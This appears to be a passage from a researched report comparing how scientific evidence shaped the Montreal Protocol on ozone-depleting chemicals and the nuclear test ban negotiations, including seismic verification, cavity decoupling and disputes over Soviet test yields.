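| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
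| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 |

The treaty's estimated benefits were about 170 times its costs. Even if the EPA had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, the United States would still have gained by cutting CFCs on its own (1,373 ÷ 50 ≈ 27, against a cost of 21). Negotiators did not have this table in early 1987, but the President's Council of Economic Advisers had reached a similar conclusion. According to Benedick's memoir, *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), the council's study found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, using either industry's or the EPA's cost estimates. The finding helped the treaty's supporters in a bitter dispute inside the administration, and President Reagan approved a strong negotiating position in June.

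These sums could not have been done without science, although they are often cited as evidence that interest, rather than science, produced the treaty. The estimated benefits came from a chain of models that calculated ozone loss from emissions, ultraviolet light from ozone loss, and the number of cancers from ultraviolet light. The assumed growth in emissions could make a large difference. Haas notes that projected health effects were 90 per cent greater with CFC emissions growing at 2.5 per cent a year than at 1.2 per cent. Before 1974, an official doing the same sum would have put the benefits at zero. Barrett's figures show why the United States found the science worth acting on.

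They also don't explain why Britain resisted deep cuts in 1987 but supported a phase-out in 1989. CFCs threatened British lives too, and that threat did not suddenly increase between those years.

### When the companies changed their minds

The dates when producers changed position allow a closer comparison with the science. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) gives many of these dates.

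| Date | State of the science | Companies and governments |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1980 | CFCs under suspicion, forecasts unstable | Producers dispute the hypothesis, while DuPont spends about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s |
| Early 1980s | Forecasts of ozone loss fall | DuPont drops the research |
| 1986 | Joint assessment published, cause of the ozone hole disputed | DuPont revives the research and supports a cap on the growth of emissions |
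| September 1987 | Cause of the hole still disputed | Governments agree to halve CFCs, and Atochem of France opposes the treaty to the end |
| March 1988 | Ozone Trends Panel blames CFCs for the hole | DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs |
| March 1989 | Causes largely settled | The European Community agrees to end CFC use by 2000 |

Many observers suspected that DuPont had backed regulation in 1986 to create a market for chemicals that only it could make. Falkner shows that DuPont had the resources for such a plan. It committed over $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any rival. But in 1988 the industry did not expect to sell HFC-134a, the leading replacement in refrigeration, before 1993. DuPont had also asked for a cap on growth, which would have created a much smaller market for substitutes than a ban.

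DuPont's decision to phase out CFCs is the best evidence that science changed a major producer's mind. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March the company announced the phase-out. Its production costs cannot have changed much in three weeks. But countries had already signed the treaty, which guaranteed a shrinking market for CFCs and a growing one for substitutes. The panel's report might have had less effect on a company that did not expect those changes in the market.

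An accident of procedure also mattered in Europe. Haas explains that the past, present and future chairs of the Community's environment ministers drafted its initial positions, and that the chair rotated every six months. In mid-1987 Britain left this group and West Germany, which was moving towards a complete phase-out, joined it. Britain could still block a decision in the full committee but no longer helped write the proposals.

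Commercial interest is clearest in the next round. DuPont and Atochem expanded production of HCFCs, which damage ozone, though much less than CFCs do, and also developed HFCs, which contain no chlorine. ICI moved more decisively into HFCs and told the British government that an early switch was feasible. By the early 1990s, according to Falkner, Europe and the United States had nearly swapped roles. Most European governments wanted HCFCs phased out early and the United States was more reluctant, although scientists on both sides of the Atlantic used the same ozone depletion potentials.

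### Keeping everyone in

A country that stayed outside the treaty would still benefit from a thicker ozone layer and could sell CFCs to anyone. Barrett's main argument is that the negotiators changed this incentive to stay out. Article 4 required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later of products containing them, such as refrigerators. Once the largest markets had joined, a country outside would lose more in trade than it saved by avoiding controls. The treaty could not take effect until at least eleven states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no government had to cut consumption alone.

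Trade rules did less to persuade China and India, which had large domestic markets and could make their own CFCs. In London in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of compliance in poorer ones. They promised $160 million for the first three years, and $80 million more if China and India joined. Both joined within two years. Atmospheric models cannot explain the timing, since both countries had the same scientific reason to join in 1987.

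The parties do not always follow their experts when money is at stake. *Rwanda* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that before the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the treaty's technology and economics panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. The parties agreed on $695 million for the fund, according to the Ozone Secretariat, including $335 million carried over from earlier years.

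### What each explanation leaves out

Science passes the four-part test most clearly on which chemicals the treaty covered. The warning from Würzburg reached negotiators before the Community accepted a wider list, and it influenced the text. Economic interest alone would have favoured a short list, because Japan's electronics industry relied on CFC-113. But economic interest probably helps explain what governments left out. The treaty did not control HCFCs in 1987, and Falkner notes that they became a major part of the industry's plans for replacing CFCs.

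None of the theories explains the 50 per cent cut well. The models and the American cost-benefit figures both supported deeper cuts. The Americans had opened by proposing reductions of up to 95 per cent, against the Community's 20, and 50 per cent was a figure both sides could defend at home. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme predicts the two opening positions but not the compromise between them.

Neither costs nor scientific consensus easily explains why governments signed in 1987. The main substitutes were still years from sale, and the decisive evidence about the ozone hole arrived just after the signing. Litfin's account explains the timing best, because the argument for precaution did not depend on that evidence. The threat of American trade legislation is a second reason for that year. There would have been no treaty without the science, but governments might well have signed only a freeze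 in 1987 and gone no further if they had not expected affordable substitutes.

### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

By 2010 every party was supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11 for ordinary uses. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the United States National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

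The scientists had inferred the emissions from measurements of the air. The upper atmosphere destroys a roughly known share of the CFC-11 in the air each year, so emissions equal the amount destroyed minus the fall in the total. In rounded figures, if the air holds 5 million tonnes and each tonne lasts 50 years on average, 100,000 tonnes disappear annually. If the total falls by only 45,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 55,000. If the fall then slows to 30,000, emissions have risen to 70,000. A change in the winds could also slow the fall, so the team checked the difference in concentration between the hemispheres and found that it had widened, which pointed to a new source in the north.

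Finding the source took a different kind of model. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the concentration of CFC-11 jumps when the wind brings polluted air. A transport model uses weather records to work out where each parcel of air has been. For each measurement, the researchers could then write

y = b + s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + …

where y is the measured concentration, b is the clean background level, e₁ is the emission rate of the first region, and s₁ is the model's estimate of how strongly that region affects the station at that hour. With thousands of measurements under different winds, they could solve for the emissions. They found that eastern China was releasing about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Several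 versions of the calculation, run by different groups, agreed.

Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. The Chinese government inspected factories, closed illegal plants and promised to build its own monitoring network. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–2012 average. The treaty relied on governments to report their own production, so only independent measurement could show that the reports were wrong. China had joined on terms it found acceptable, but individual foam makers still gained by cheating.

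Scientists could not locate the rest of the increase because much of the world is too far from any of the stations. At Kigali in 2026, the parties discussed new stations, particularly in the global South, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on operating arrangements for the host countries. Reported emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, also did not match observed emissions, so the parties encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily and asked the scientists for more analysis.

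### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The 2022 assessment projected that, if countries kept their policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). WMO has since released the executive summary of the 2026 edition, and the full report is due at the end of the year. In November, NOAA (2026) said the ozone layer was still on track to recover later this century.

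A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence of the trend because the weather over Antarctica varies so much. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, after an unusually strong ring of polar winds kept the air inside it cold. It peaked at 10.5 million square miles and, according to NOAA's report, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 level.

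Chlorine from the long-lived chemicals that the treaty controls is falling by about 15 parts per trillion a year, according to UNEP (2023), while chlorine from short-lived gases outside the treaty is rising by about 2. A larger worry is feedstock, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products. The treaty does not restrict it, because experts in the 1990s thought well-run plants leaked only about 0.5 per cent of production. Reimann (2026) points out that they made this estimate just before the phase-out of CFC-11 and CFC-12, when nobody expected most other feedstocks to matter much. His team now projects leaks of 3.6 per cent. IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* puts the resulting delay in mid-latitude ozone recovery at 6 to 11 years.

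## Why did agreed seismology in 1958 not lead to a full nuclear test ban?

In August 1958 scientists from the Soviet bloc and the West agreed that a network of about 170 stations could police a ban on nuclear tests. Five years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that let them keep testing underground. The scientists had relied on measurements of a single underground explosion, and when the Americans measured several more, the two sides disagreed about what the results meant. Seismologists later solved much of the technical problem, but the governments still could not agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union should accept.

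### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A buried nuclear explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction, so the ground at any distant station first moves away from the source. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing the ground outward in some directions and pulling it inward in others. A station can detect either event if the signal is stronger than the constant trembling of the ground, but to tell the two apart by the main method of 1958, seismologists had to read the direction of the first movement at several stations.

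The first-motion test could indicate that an event was an earthquake but could not prove that it was a bomb. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Goal of Peace* explained, a mixture of inward and outward first motions suggests an earthquake, while outward motion at every station only raises suspicion of an explosion. An earthquake can produce the same reading if all the stations happen to lie where it pushed the ground outward. The first motion is also easily lost in background noise, so a station may record an event without showing which way the ground moved first. Small explosions are even harder to identify, because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones.

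### Geneva, summer 1958

President Eisenhower insisted that scientists agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had dismissed talks between scientists as a delaying tactic but accepted them in May 1958. The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a joint team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent their own. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the American delegation included Ernest Lawrence, who opposed a ban, and Robert Bacher, a moderate supporter, under a neutral chairman, James Fisk. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet side.

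The experts bargained over the size of the network. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for the CIA, recalls that the Soviet scientists wanted 100 stations to cover explosions down to 1 kiloton. The Western team calculated that this would take about 650, because ruling out 90 per cent of earthquakes required five stations to record a clear first motion from each event. It then suggested designing for 5 kilotons instead. For that threshold, the Western scientists wanted 160 to 170 stations and the Soviets wanted 130. The Soviets accepted the Western figure just before the conference ended.

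The agreed network would have 160 to 170 posts on land, 60 of them on islands, and about ten ships. Each post would need some 30 specialists, and 15 to 20 posts would be in the Soviet Union. The experts expected the network to identify at least 90 per cent of underground disturbances equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. That would leave 20 to 100 unexplained events a year, and inspectors would have to visit their sites. At 1 kiloton the network would detect underground explosions but could distinguish only a small share of them from earthquakes.

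Soviet scientists tended to argue from theory that detection was easy, while the Americans argued from measurements that it was hard. One Soviet Nobel laureate suggested that some experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories. Yet the Soviets accepted the principle of inspection, many posts on their territory, and foreign observers on flights to collect radioactive debris. Many American delegates had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a weak system it could evade. Scoville reports that every Western representative he asked had dropped this suspicion by the end, and that the Soviets had pressed for a more sensitive network than the West proposed.

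All these estimates for underground tests depended on Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada in September 1957. The experts had to extrapolate from it to larger explosions and to countries with different rock.

The report affected policy at once. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty based on it and to stop testing for a year once talks began. His offer included an awkward condition, progress on other disarmament, which *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) traces to the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built American nuclear weapons. Khrushchev, by contrast, said the report confirmed that science could already detect any explosion, and he called the American demand for a working control system artificial. The negotiations opened on 31 October.

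### Five more explosions

The United States finished a last series of tests, Hardtack II, just before the talks began. Seven of its 37 tests were underground, and five of those produced useful seismic signals. The signals were at most about 60 per cent as strong as the Rainier test had led seismologists to expect, and the first motion was weaker than expected at distances beyond 2,000 kilometres. Air Force seismologists concluded that what the experts had said about 5-kiloton explosions applied more nearly to 20-kiloton ones, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* from December 1958. Fisk told the meeting that detection had hardly changed and that the problem was identification.

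If signal strength is proportional to yield, a signal at 60 per cent of its expected strength raises a 5-kiloton limit only to about 8 kilotons (5 ÷ 0.6). The weaker first motion presumably accounts for most of the remaining gap. Fisk warned that further tests could move the estimate in either direction, since five explosions were still very few.

The officials considered adding instruments, increasing inspections, allowing small underground tests, and banning only tests in the atmosphere. The AEC favoured the atmospheric ban, on the principle that a treaty should prohibit only what the parties could detect and identify. Such a ban was also the core of the treaty agreed more than four years later, in 1963. The AEC also had an interest in reading the new data pessimistically, because it wanted to go on developing weapons.

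James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, asked a panel under Lloyd Berkner to find ways to improve the network without adding staffed posts. The panel proposed putting 100 seismometers at each post, where the experts had planned about ten. Averaging the readings reduces random noise by the square root of the number of instruments, so ten times as many instruments make a signal about three times clearer (√10 ≈ 3.2). The panel's recommendations also led to Vela Uniform, a large American seismology research programme.

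In July 1959, Bacher's advisory group considered a bolder option, placing unmanned stations 150 to 170 kilometres apart. These would identify nearly all earthquakes and could detect explosions of about 50 tons. But according to a State Department memorandum, the Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, had told the head of the AEC that his country could never accept so many stations.

### Hiding a test in a cavity

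Meanwhile Albert Latter and other physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had worked out how a state might cheat on a ban. Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, had suggested the work. The method, called decoupling, was to explode the bomb in a large underground cavity. In an ordinary underground test, the rock is packed tightly around the bomb, and the shock crushes it and pushes it permanently outward. In a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it presses on the walls. If the pressure is low enough, the rock springs back to its original shape, and much weaker seismic waves travel outward.

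The pressure depends on the energy released divided by the volume of the cavity. The volume therefore has to grow in proportion to the yield, and the radius in proportion to its cube root. Richards (2000), in *Seismology and CTBT Verification*, gives a rule for hard rock about a kilometre down:

r ≥ 25 × Y^(1/3)

where r is the radius in metres and Y the yield in kilotons. Hiding 10 kilotons would take a sphere about 54 metres in radius, with a volume of roughly 650,000 cubic metres. Bacher's group put the volume at about a million cubic metres and the cost at $2–4 million. A year later the seismologist Frank Press, in *Scientific Aspects of the Nuclear Test Ban*, estimated $5–20 million for such a hole and about two years of digging for 5 kilotons. The digging itself might attract attention, and in 1960 it was practical only in salt, which engineers can dissolve with hot water.

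Latter's group calculated that a cavity could weaken the seismic signal 300 times, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a 1-kiloton one. The figure came from comparing a hypothetical explosion in salt with the real Rainier test in tuff, a volcanic rock, so it partly reflected the difference between the rocks. Researchers then tested the idea with chemical explosives in the Cowboy series. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* describes eight shots in two spherical holes in a salt dome, with nine tightly packed shots for comparison. Press took the results as confirmation that decoupling worked.

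The negotiators of 1959 had only the theory, which was not tested with nuclear explosions until after the treaty. In October 1964 the United States set off Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton device packed tightly in a Mississippi salt dome, which left a cavity about 17 metres in radius. In December 1966 it exploded a 0.38-kiloton device, Sterling, inside that cavity, and seismologists compared the signals. The rule for hard rock gives a radius of 18 metres for 0.38 kilotons, so the cavity was about the right size. According to *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt*, the Soviet Union carried out a similar pair of explosions in 1971 and 1976. Richards estimates that a cavity can reduce the signal by a factor of at most about 70, less than a quarter of Latter's figure. He also doubts that anyone could build the 200-metre-wide cavity needed to hide 70 kilotons.

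### The scientists divide by nationality

Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the Hardtack data. In November 1959 they agreed to another technical meeting, Technical Working Group 2, and many of the same scientists returned to Geneva. Fedorov treated the 1958 report as binding and called the American results mere "views", while the Americans had instructions to update the report.

The two delegations disagreed about almost every step in using seismic signals to detect an explosion. The Soviets said the American seismograph, the Benioff, distorted the signals and did not meet the 1958 specification. Fisk replied that no existing instrument met it. One Soviet seismologist argued that decoupling, or setting off the explosion in a large cavity, would make essentially no difference to the signal, and another argued that it might even strengthen it.

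The sharpest dispute was over magnitude, a logarithmic scale on which each additional unit means ground motion ten times as large. Yurii Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, excluded readings from two Californian stations and from every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, calling them unreliable. The American statistician John Tukey replied that other statisticians would find this very peculiar. The Americans then fitted the formula M = 3.65 + log Y to the explosions, while the Soviets fitted M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y, where M is magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons.

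| Yield | Magnitude, American formula | Magnitude, Soviet formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 |

The formulas nearly agree at 20 kilotons and differ most for small explosions, which the Soviets had left out of their calculation. A difference of half a unit of magnitude matters because weaker earthquakes are so much more common. The 1958 experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans now estimated 25,000, while the Soviets estimated first 7,400 and then 3,000.

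Richards equates magnitude 4 with about half a kiloton, which matches the Soviet formula, whereas the American formula gives about 2.2 kilotons. The comparison is rough, because the type of rock affects the signal and the magnitude scales of the 1950s did not match one another. It does suggest that the Americans interpreted the data too pessimistically, even if the Soviets had poor reasons for discarding readings.

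Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, but he found no evidence in the official records that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments. The American instructions did not tell the delegates to stress disagreement. Hans Bethe, who wanted a test ban, defended the decoupling theory alongside Latter, who opposed one. At talks that summer, the Soviets had also accepted almost the whole American position on detecting high-altitude explosions.

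These scientists knew the same physics but lacked a common standard for judging whether a claim is valid, which Haas considered essential to an epistemic community. They had not agreed beforehand which stations to count or which magnitude scale to use. Fedorov complained that the magnitude dispute was "boiling down to horse-trading", and the delegations handed it back to the diplomats. The ozone modellers who met at Würzburg in 1987, by contrast, agreed on their scenarios first, which left much less room for argument about the results.

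### How many inspections?

By then the diplomats had begun to discuss a fixed number of inspection visits a year, an idea that the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had suggested and Khrushchev had taken up. Bacher's group found that the chance of catching a violator depended mainly on three things: how many events could be explained from instrument readings, how many of the rest inspectors could visit, and how often a visit would produce proof.

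Suppose a country has 100 unexplained seismic events a year, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors who visit the right site find proof half the time. With 3 randomly chosen inspections a year, the chance of exposing the test is 1.5 per cent (3/100 × 0.5). With 20, it is 10 per cent. If the country tests once a year for five years, the chance of catching it at least once is about 7 per cent with 3 inspections a year and 41 per cent with 20. Intelligence about where to look would improve these odds.

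Press reported in 1960 that the Soviets were offering several visits a year and the Americans wanted a few tens. He thought a number halfway between would be too few for security. Eisenhower and Macmillan had proposed a treaty banning larger explosions, with a temporary halt to smaller ones while both sides did joint research. Soviet scientists agreed in principle that May to take part, which surprised many Americans. They asked to open and examine each American device, which Press considered reasonable, but refused any experiments on decoupling because they thought it immoral to study better ways of hiding explosions.

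The research soon strengthened the case for a treaty. American officials had expected between 60 and 100 unidentified seismic events a year in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75, the threshold they then proposed. Vela scientists reduced the estimate to between 10 and 15. The 12 to 20 inspections that the West had earlier demanded would have covered nearly all of them. By the calculation above, 3 inspections among 15 events give the same 10 per cent chance of exposing a secret test as 20 among 100.

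However, the United States had dropped the threshold in March 1962, and counting smaller events brought the total to between 50 and 75. It now asked for fewer inspections, "a double handful at most" in the words of a British delegate, and let each country staff the stations on its own territory. The Soviet Union still rejected any obligatory inspection. Its delegates said that national instruments were enough and that the West wanted inspectors to find military targets. Better seismology had narrowed the disagreement but could not resolve the Soviet objection to foreign inspectors.

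### Would the 1958 network have been good enough?

In 1996, the seismologists Paul Richards and John Zavales judged that the network proposed in 1958 would have performed better than was required at the time. American officials had reached a similar view by 1962. Jacobson and Stein report that, based on the Vela findings, essentially the same network could have detected explosions down to 1 kiloton in tuff, although the experts had expected it to be relatively ineffective between 1 and 5 kilotons. They concluded that the West would have run less risk with it than anyone had thought in 1958.

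Sceptics argued that a state could cheat even if the detection network worked as planned. Paul Nitze, a senior Defense Department official, told senators in 1962 that under the smaller network then proposed, a state could test 2 or 3 kilotons in loose, dry soil with some confidence of escaping detection, and could hide well over 10 kilotons in a large cavity. He said most of the important scientific principles could be studied in tests below 3 kilotons. Improving a network lowers the yield at which cheating becomes risky, but never to zero, and seismologists could not tell senators how much secret testing the country could tolerate.

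In 1958, Scoville thought that the proposed system, with inspections, would deter any country from secret tests above 1 kiloton, because it could never feel safe from exposure. Richards makes a related argument about decoupling. A cheat would have to find suitable rock, dig the cavity and dispose of the spoil unseen, contain the radioactive gas, and do so often enough to develop a weapon. He thinks only a country already experienced in underground testing could manage all this, at a cost of billions of dollars, and such a country would have little left to learn. But Richards had forty years of data to draw on, and a cautious official in 1959 had good reason to worry about decoupling, a theory that even Bethe accepted.

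### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union mostly refrained from testing, without inspections, from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in the autumn of 1961. In August 1962 the Western powers proposed two draft treaties, one banning all tests and the other banning all but underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected both. It said that the partial ban would legalise underground testing, but on 5 August 1963 it signed a similar treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water and set up no international control system.

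By then scientists had given the public strong reasons to object to atmospheric tests, which spread strontium-90, a radioactive element that the body absorbs much like calcium. Researchers in St Louis collected 300,000 baby teeth between 1958 and 1970 and found that strontium-90 had risen most steeply during periods of heavy testing, although the nearest test site was over a thousand miles away. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* credits such evidence with convincing leaders to sign the 1963 partial test ban. That probably claims too much, since the National Security Archive finds that American concerns also included pressure from allies, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of nuclear weapons. But fallout crossed borders, which helped to make testing an issue for countries without nuclear weapons. In July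 1962 Brazil urged negotiators to concentrate on atmospheric and space tests, partly because they were the most dangerous, and the other non-aligned delegations came to support this.

Fallout also made these tests easier to detect. An aircraft outside Soviet airspace could collect debris from an atmospheric explosion, and the debris proved the explosion was nuclear. The Western draft also prohibited any other explosion that sent debris beyond the borders of the country responsible. That autumn, a Western resolution at the United Nations proposed banning tests where fallout was of international concern and where states could detect them without international controls. The fallout and detection arguments therefore led to almost the same list of banned tests, and it is impossible to tell from the text alone which mattered more.

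American officials accepted gaps in detection elsewhere, which weakens the argument that detection problems prevented a full ban. Nitze admitted that the United States had no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was testing in deep space, and officials had decided that hydrophones to detect underwater tests were not worth the money. They thought cheating in those places was unlikely or unimportant. They wanted much greater certainty about underground tests, which both sides were still using to develop weapons.

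Neither argument explains why agreement came in 1963. Eisenhower had already offered a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Kennedy and Macmillan had offered another in September 1961. Barth credits the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with pushing both sides to negotiate seriously, which fits the fact that the Soviet position changed between August 1962 and the following summer. But the United States and the Soviet Union were also finishing large test series in those months, and Jacobson and Stein observe that both seemed to be losing interest in atmospheric tests because there was less and less to learn from them. A ban on these tests therefore required both countries to give up less than it would have earlier.

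Testing moved underground, where the nuclear powers set off about one explosion a week until the early 1990s. The Defense Department increased its funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s, and seismologists soon had hundreds of underground explosions to study. They later used data from these explosions to estimate yields under the 1974 limit.

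## How did seismology later support limits on underground tests?

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists could easily detect an explosion that large and tell it from an earthquake. Measuring its size was harder, and *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the later years of the dispute, calls yield estimation "remarkably contentious". For about a decade the United States overestimated Soviet yields. American officials accused the Soviet Union of cheating, and the treaty remained unratified until 1990.

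### A limit that left room for testing

The United States carried out a burst of large tests just before the limit took effect on 31 March 1976. A companion treaty applied the same limit to individual nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation.

Neither government gave up much by accepting the limit. In a modern warhead, one nuclear explosion, the primary, sets off a larger one, the secondary. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, estimated that primaries had maximum yields of 10 to 30 kilotons, far below the limit. They quote Richard Wagner, a Defense Department official, who said in 1986 that designers could still test every primary and be reasonably sure that the whole weapon would work.

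Both governments said they would keep to the limit, but the Senate did not consent to ratification, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions well enough. Under the treaty's protocol, each side would supply geological data and two calibration explosions for each distinct testing area. This would have improved the measurements, but the protocol would take effect only on ratification. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, adds that neither side could have independently checked the yields the other reported.

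### Turning a tremor into kilotons

Seismologists calculate a magnitude from the size of the first waves to arrive, after correcting for distance. They convert it to a yield with the same kind of formula that the two delegations had disputed in 1959:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. The constant a is the magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion, which depends heavily on the rock, and b is the rate at which magnitude rises with the logarithm of yield.

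To find a and b, seismologists need explosions of known yield. The Americans had their own tests in Nevada and some French ones in the Sahara, but the Soviet Union had announced very few of its yields. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give formulas for both countries' main test sites that rest on much later work:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

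Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

If a Soviet test registers a magnitude of 6.1, the Nevada formula gives log₁₀ Y = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, or a yield of about 490 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk formula gives log₁₀ Y = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.2, or about 160 kilotons. The first estimate is more than three times the limit, while the second is so close to it that measurement error could explain the difference.

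The two sites differ because of the rock deep beneath them. Nevada is geologically young, and the movement of the Pacific and North American plates is still deforming it. The rock under the test site is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. Semipalatinsk lies on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly, as the rock of the eastern United States does. At 150 kilotons the two formulas differ by 0.4 of a magnitude unit, so waves from the Soviet site are about two and a half times as large. Seismologists call this difference the bias.

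The bias had already caused trouble in 1960, before anyone understood it. Soviet delegates reported that a 660-ton chemical explosion had produced the same signal as 5 kilotons would have in Nevada. Albert Latter, the RAND physicist behind the decoupling theory, refused to accept this without more details. Khalturin and his colleagues think the bias makes the Soviet statement understandable.

### How a correction became an accusation

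American seismologists demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s, in studies done within the Defense Department. According to Evernden and Marsh, the government rejected the finding until 1977, then adopted a correction of 0.2 without ever explaining why, although the evidence at the time supported at least 0.4. Subtracting different corrections from a magnitude of 6.1 and then applying the Nevada formula shows how much the correction affects the estimated yield.

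| Correction for bias | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| None | 490 |
| 0.2, adopted in 1977 | 280 |
| 0.35 | 180 |
| 0.4 | 160 |
| 0.45 | 140 |

The 1977 correction made a Soviet test at the limit look nearly twice the permitted size. Suspicion grew because the magnitude of the largest tests at Semipalatinsk rose from 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 a few years later. Some American analysts inferred that the Soviets had first tested up to the limit and then exceeded it. But the Soviet Union may have moved its largest permitted tests to Semipalatinsk from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

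Seismologists checked the correction in several ways. Some waves travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada, so yields estimated from them need little or no adjustment. Those yields agreed with the usual estimates only with a correction of 0.35 to 0.45. Waves also travel more slowly through hot rock, and for decades Soviet bulletins had published the times at which earthquake waves reached Semipalatinsk. Evernden used those times to calculate a bias of 0.45.

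A third check used American intelligence agencies' estimates, based on non-seismic evidence, that the newest Soviet missile warheads had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. The government's bias correction of 0.2 put five large Soviet tests before 1976 at 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known warhead. A correction of 0.35 put them at 400 to 500 kilotons, within the range of the intelligence estimates.

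Evernden was not a neutral judge, since he had helped discover the bias and had argued for a larger correction in 1977. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's agreement with him about Soviet compliance is more telling, because the laboratory designed American nuclear weapons. Its director told Congress in 1985 that there was no evidence of cheating. Government panels of seismologists also kept recommending a larger correction, and officials increased it several times.

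Some doubt remained about the largest tests. Evernden and Marsh calculated that five of them averaged about 175 kilotons, even after a correction of 0.45. They expected some seismological detail to explain the excess over 150 kilotons, and saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 rather than 150. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist who had been on the American negotiating team in 1974, combined measurements of two kinds of seismic wave where he could and got an average of 150 kilotons for the six largest tests.

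Because yield estimates unavoidably scatter, about half of all tests held exactly at the limit will appear to exceed it. Suppose that 95 per cent of estimates fall between two-thirds of the true yield and one and a half times it. A country testing at the 150-kiloton limit will then produce an estimate above 225 kilotons about once in forty tests, while a country testing at 200 kilotons will do so in more than a quarter of its tests. Over ten tests, the chance of at least one such estimate is about 22 per cent at 150 kilotons and 96 per cent at 200. A single high estimate is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but repeated high estimates are good evidence if the formula is right. An error in the bias can raise every estimate and make an honest country's whole record look suspicious.

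The best estimates put about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests above the 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment applied the same method to American tests and found that about as many exceeded it.

Van der Vink and Paine later argued that opponents of a test ban had misrepresented the uncertainty in American procedures and then blamed seismology itself. Van der Vink had directed the congressional study, so he was defending his own conclusions, but the record of the correction supports him. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* pointed out that the path through the ground could substantially distort the signals. An opponent could treat the resulting bias as a reason to distrust the treaty rather than to correct the formula.

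### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In July 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country would stop testing, and he later extended the moratorium to February 1987. The Reagan administration refused to join. It wanted to test warheads for new missiles, and it said that nobody could verify a moratorium.

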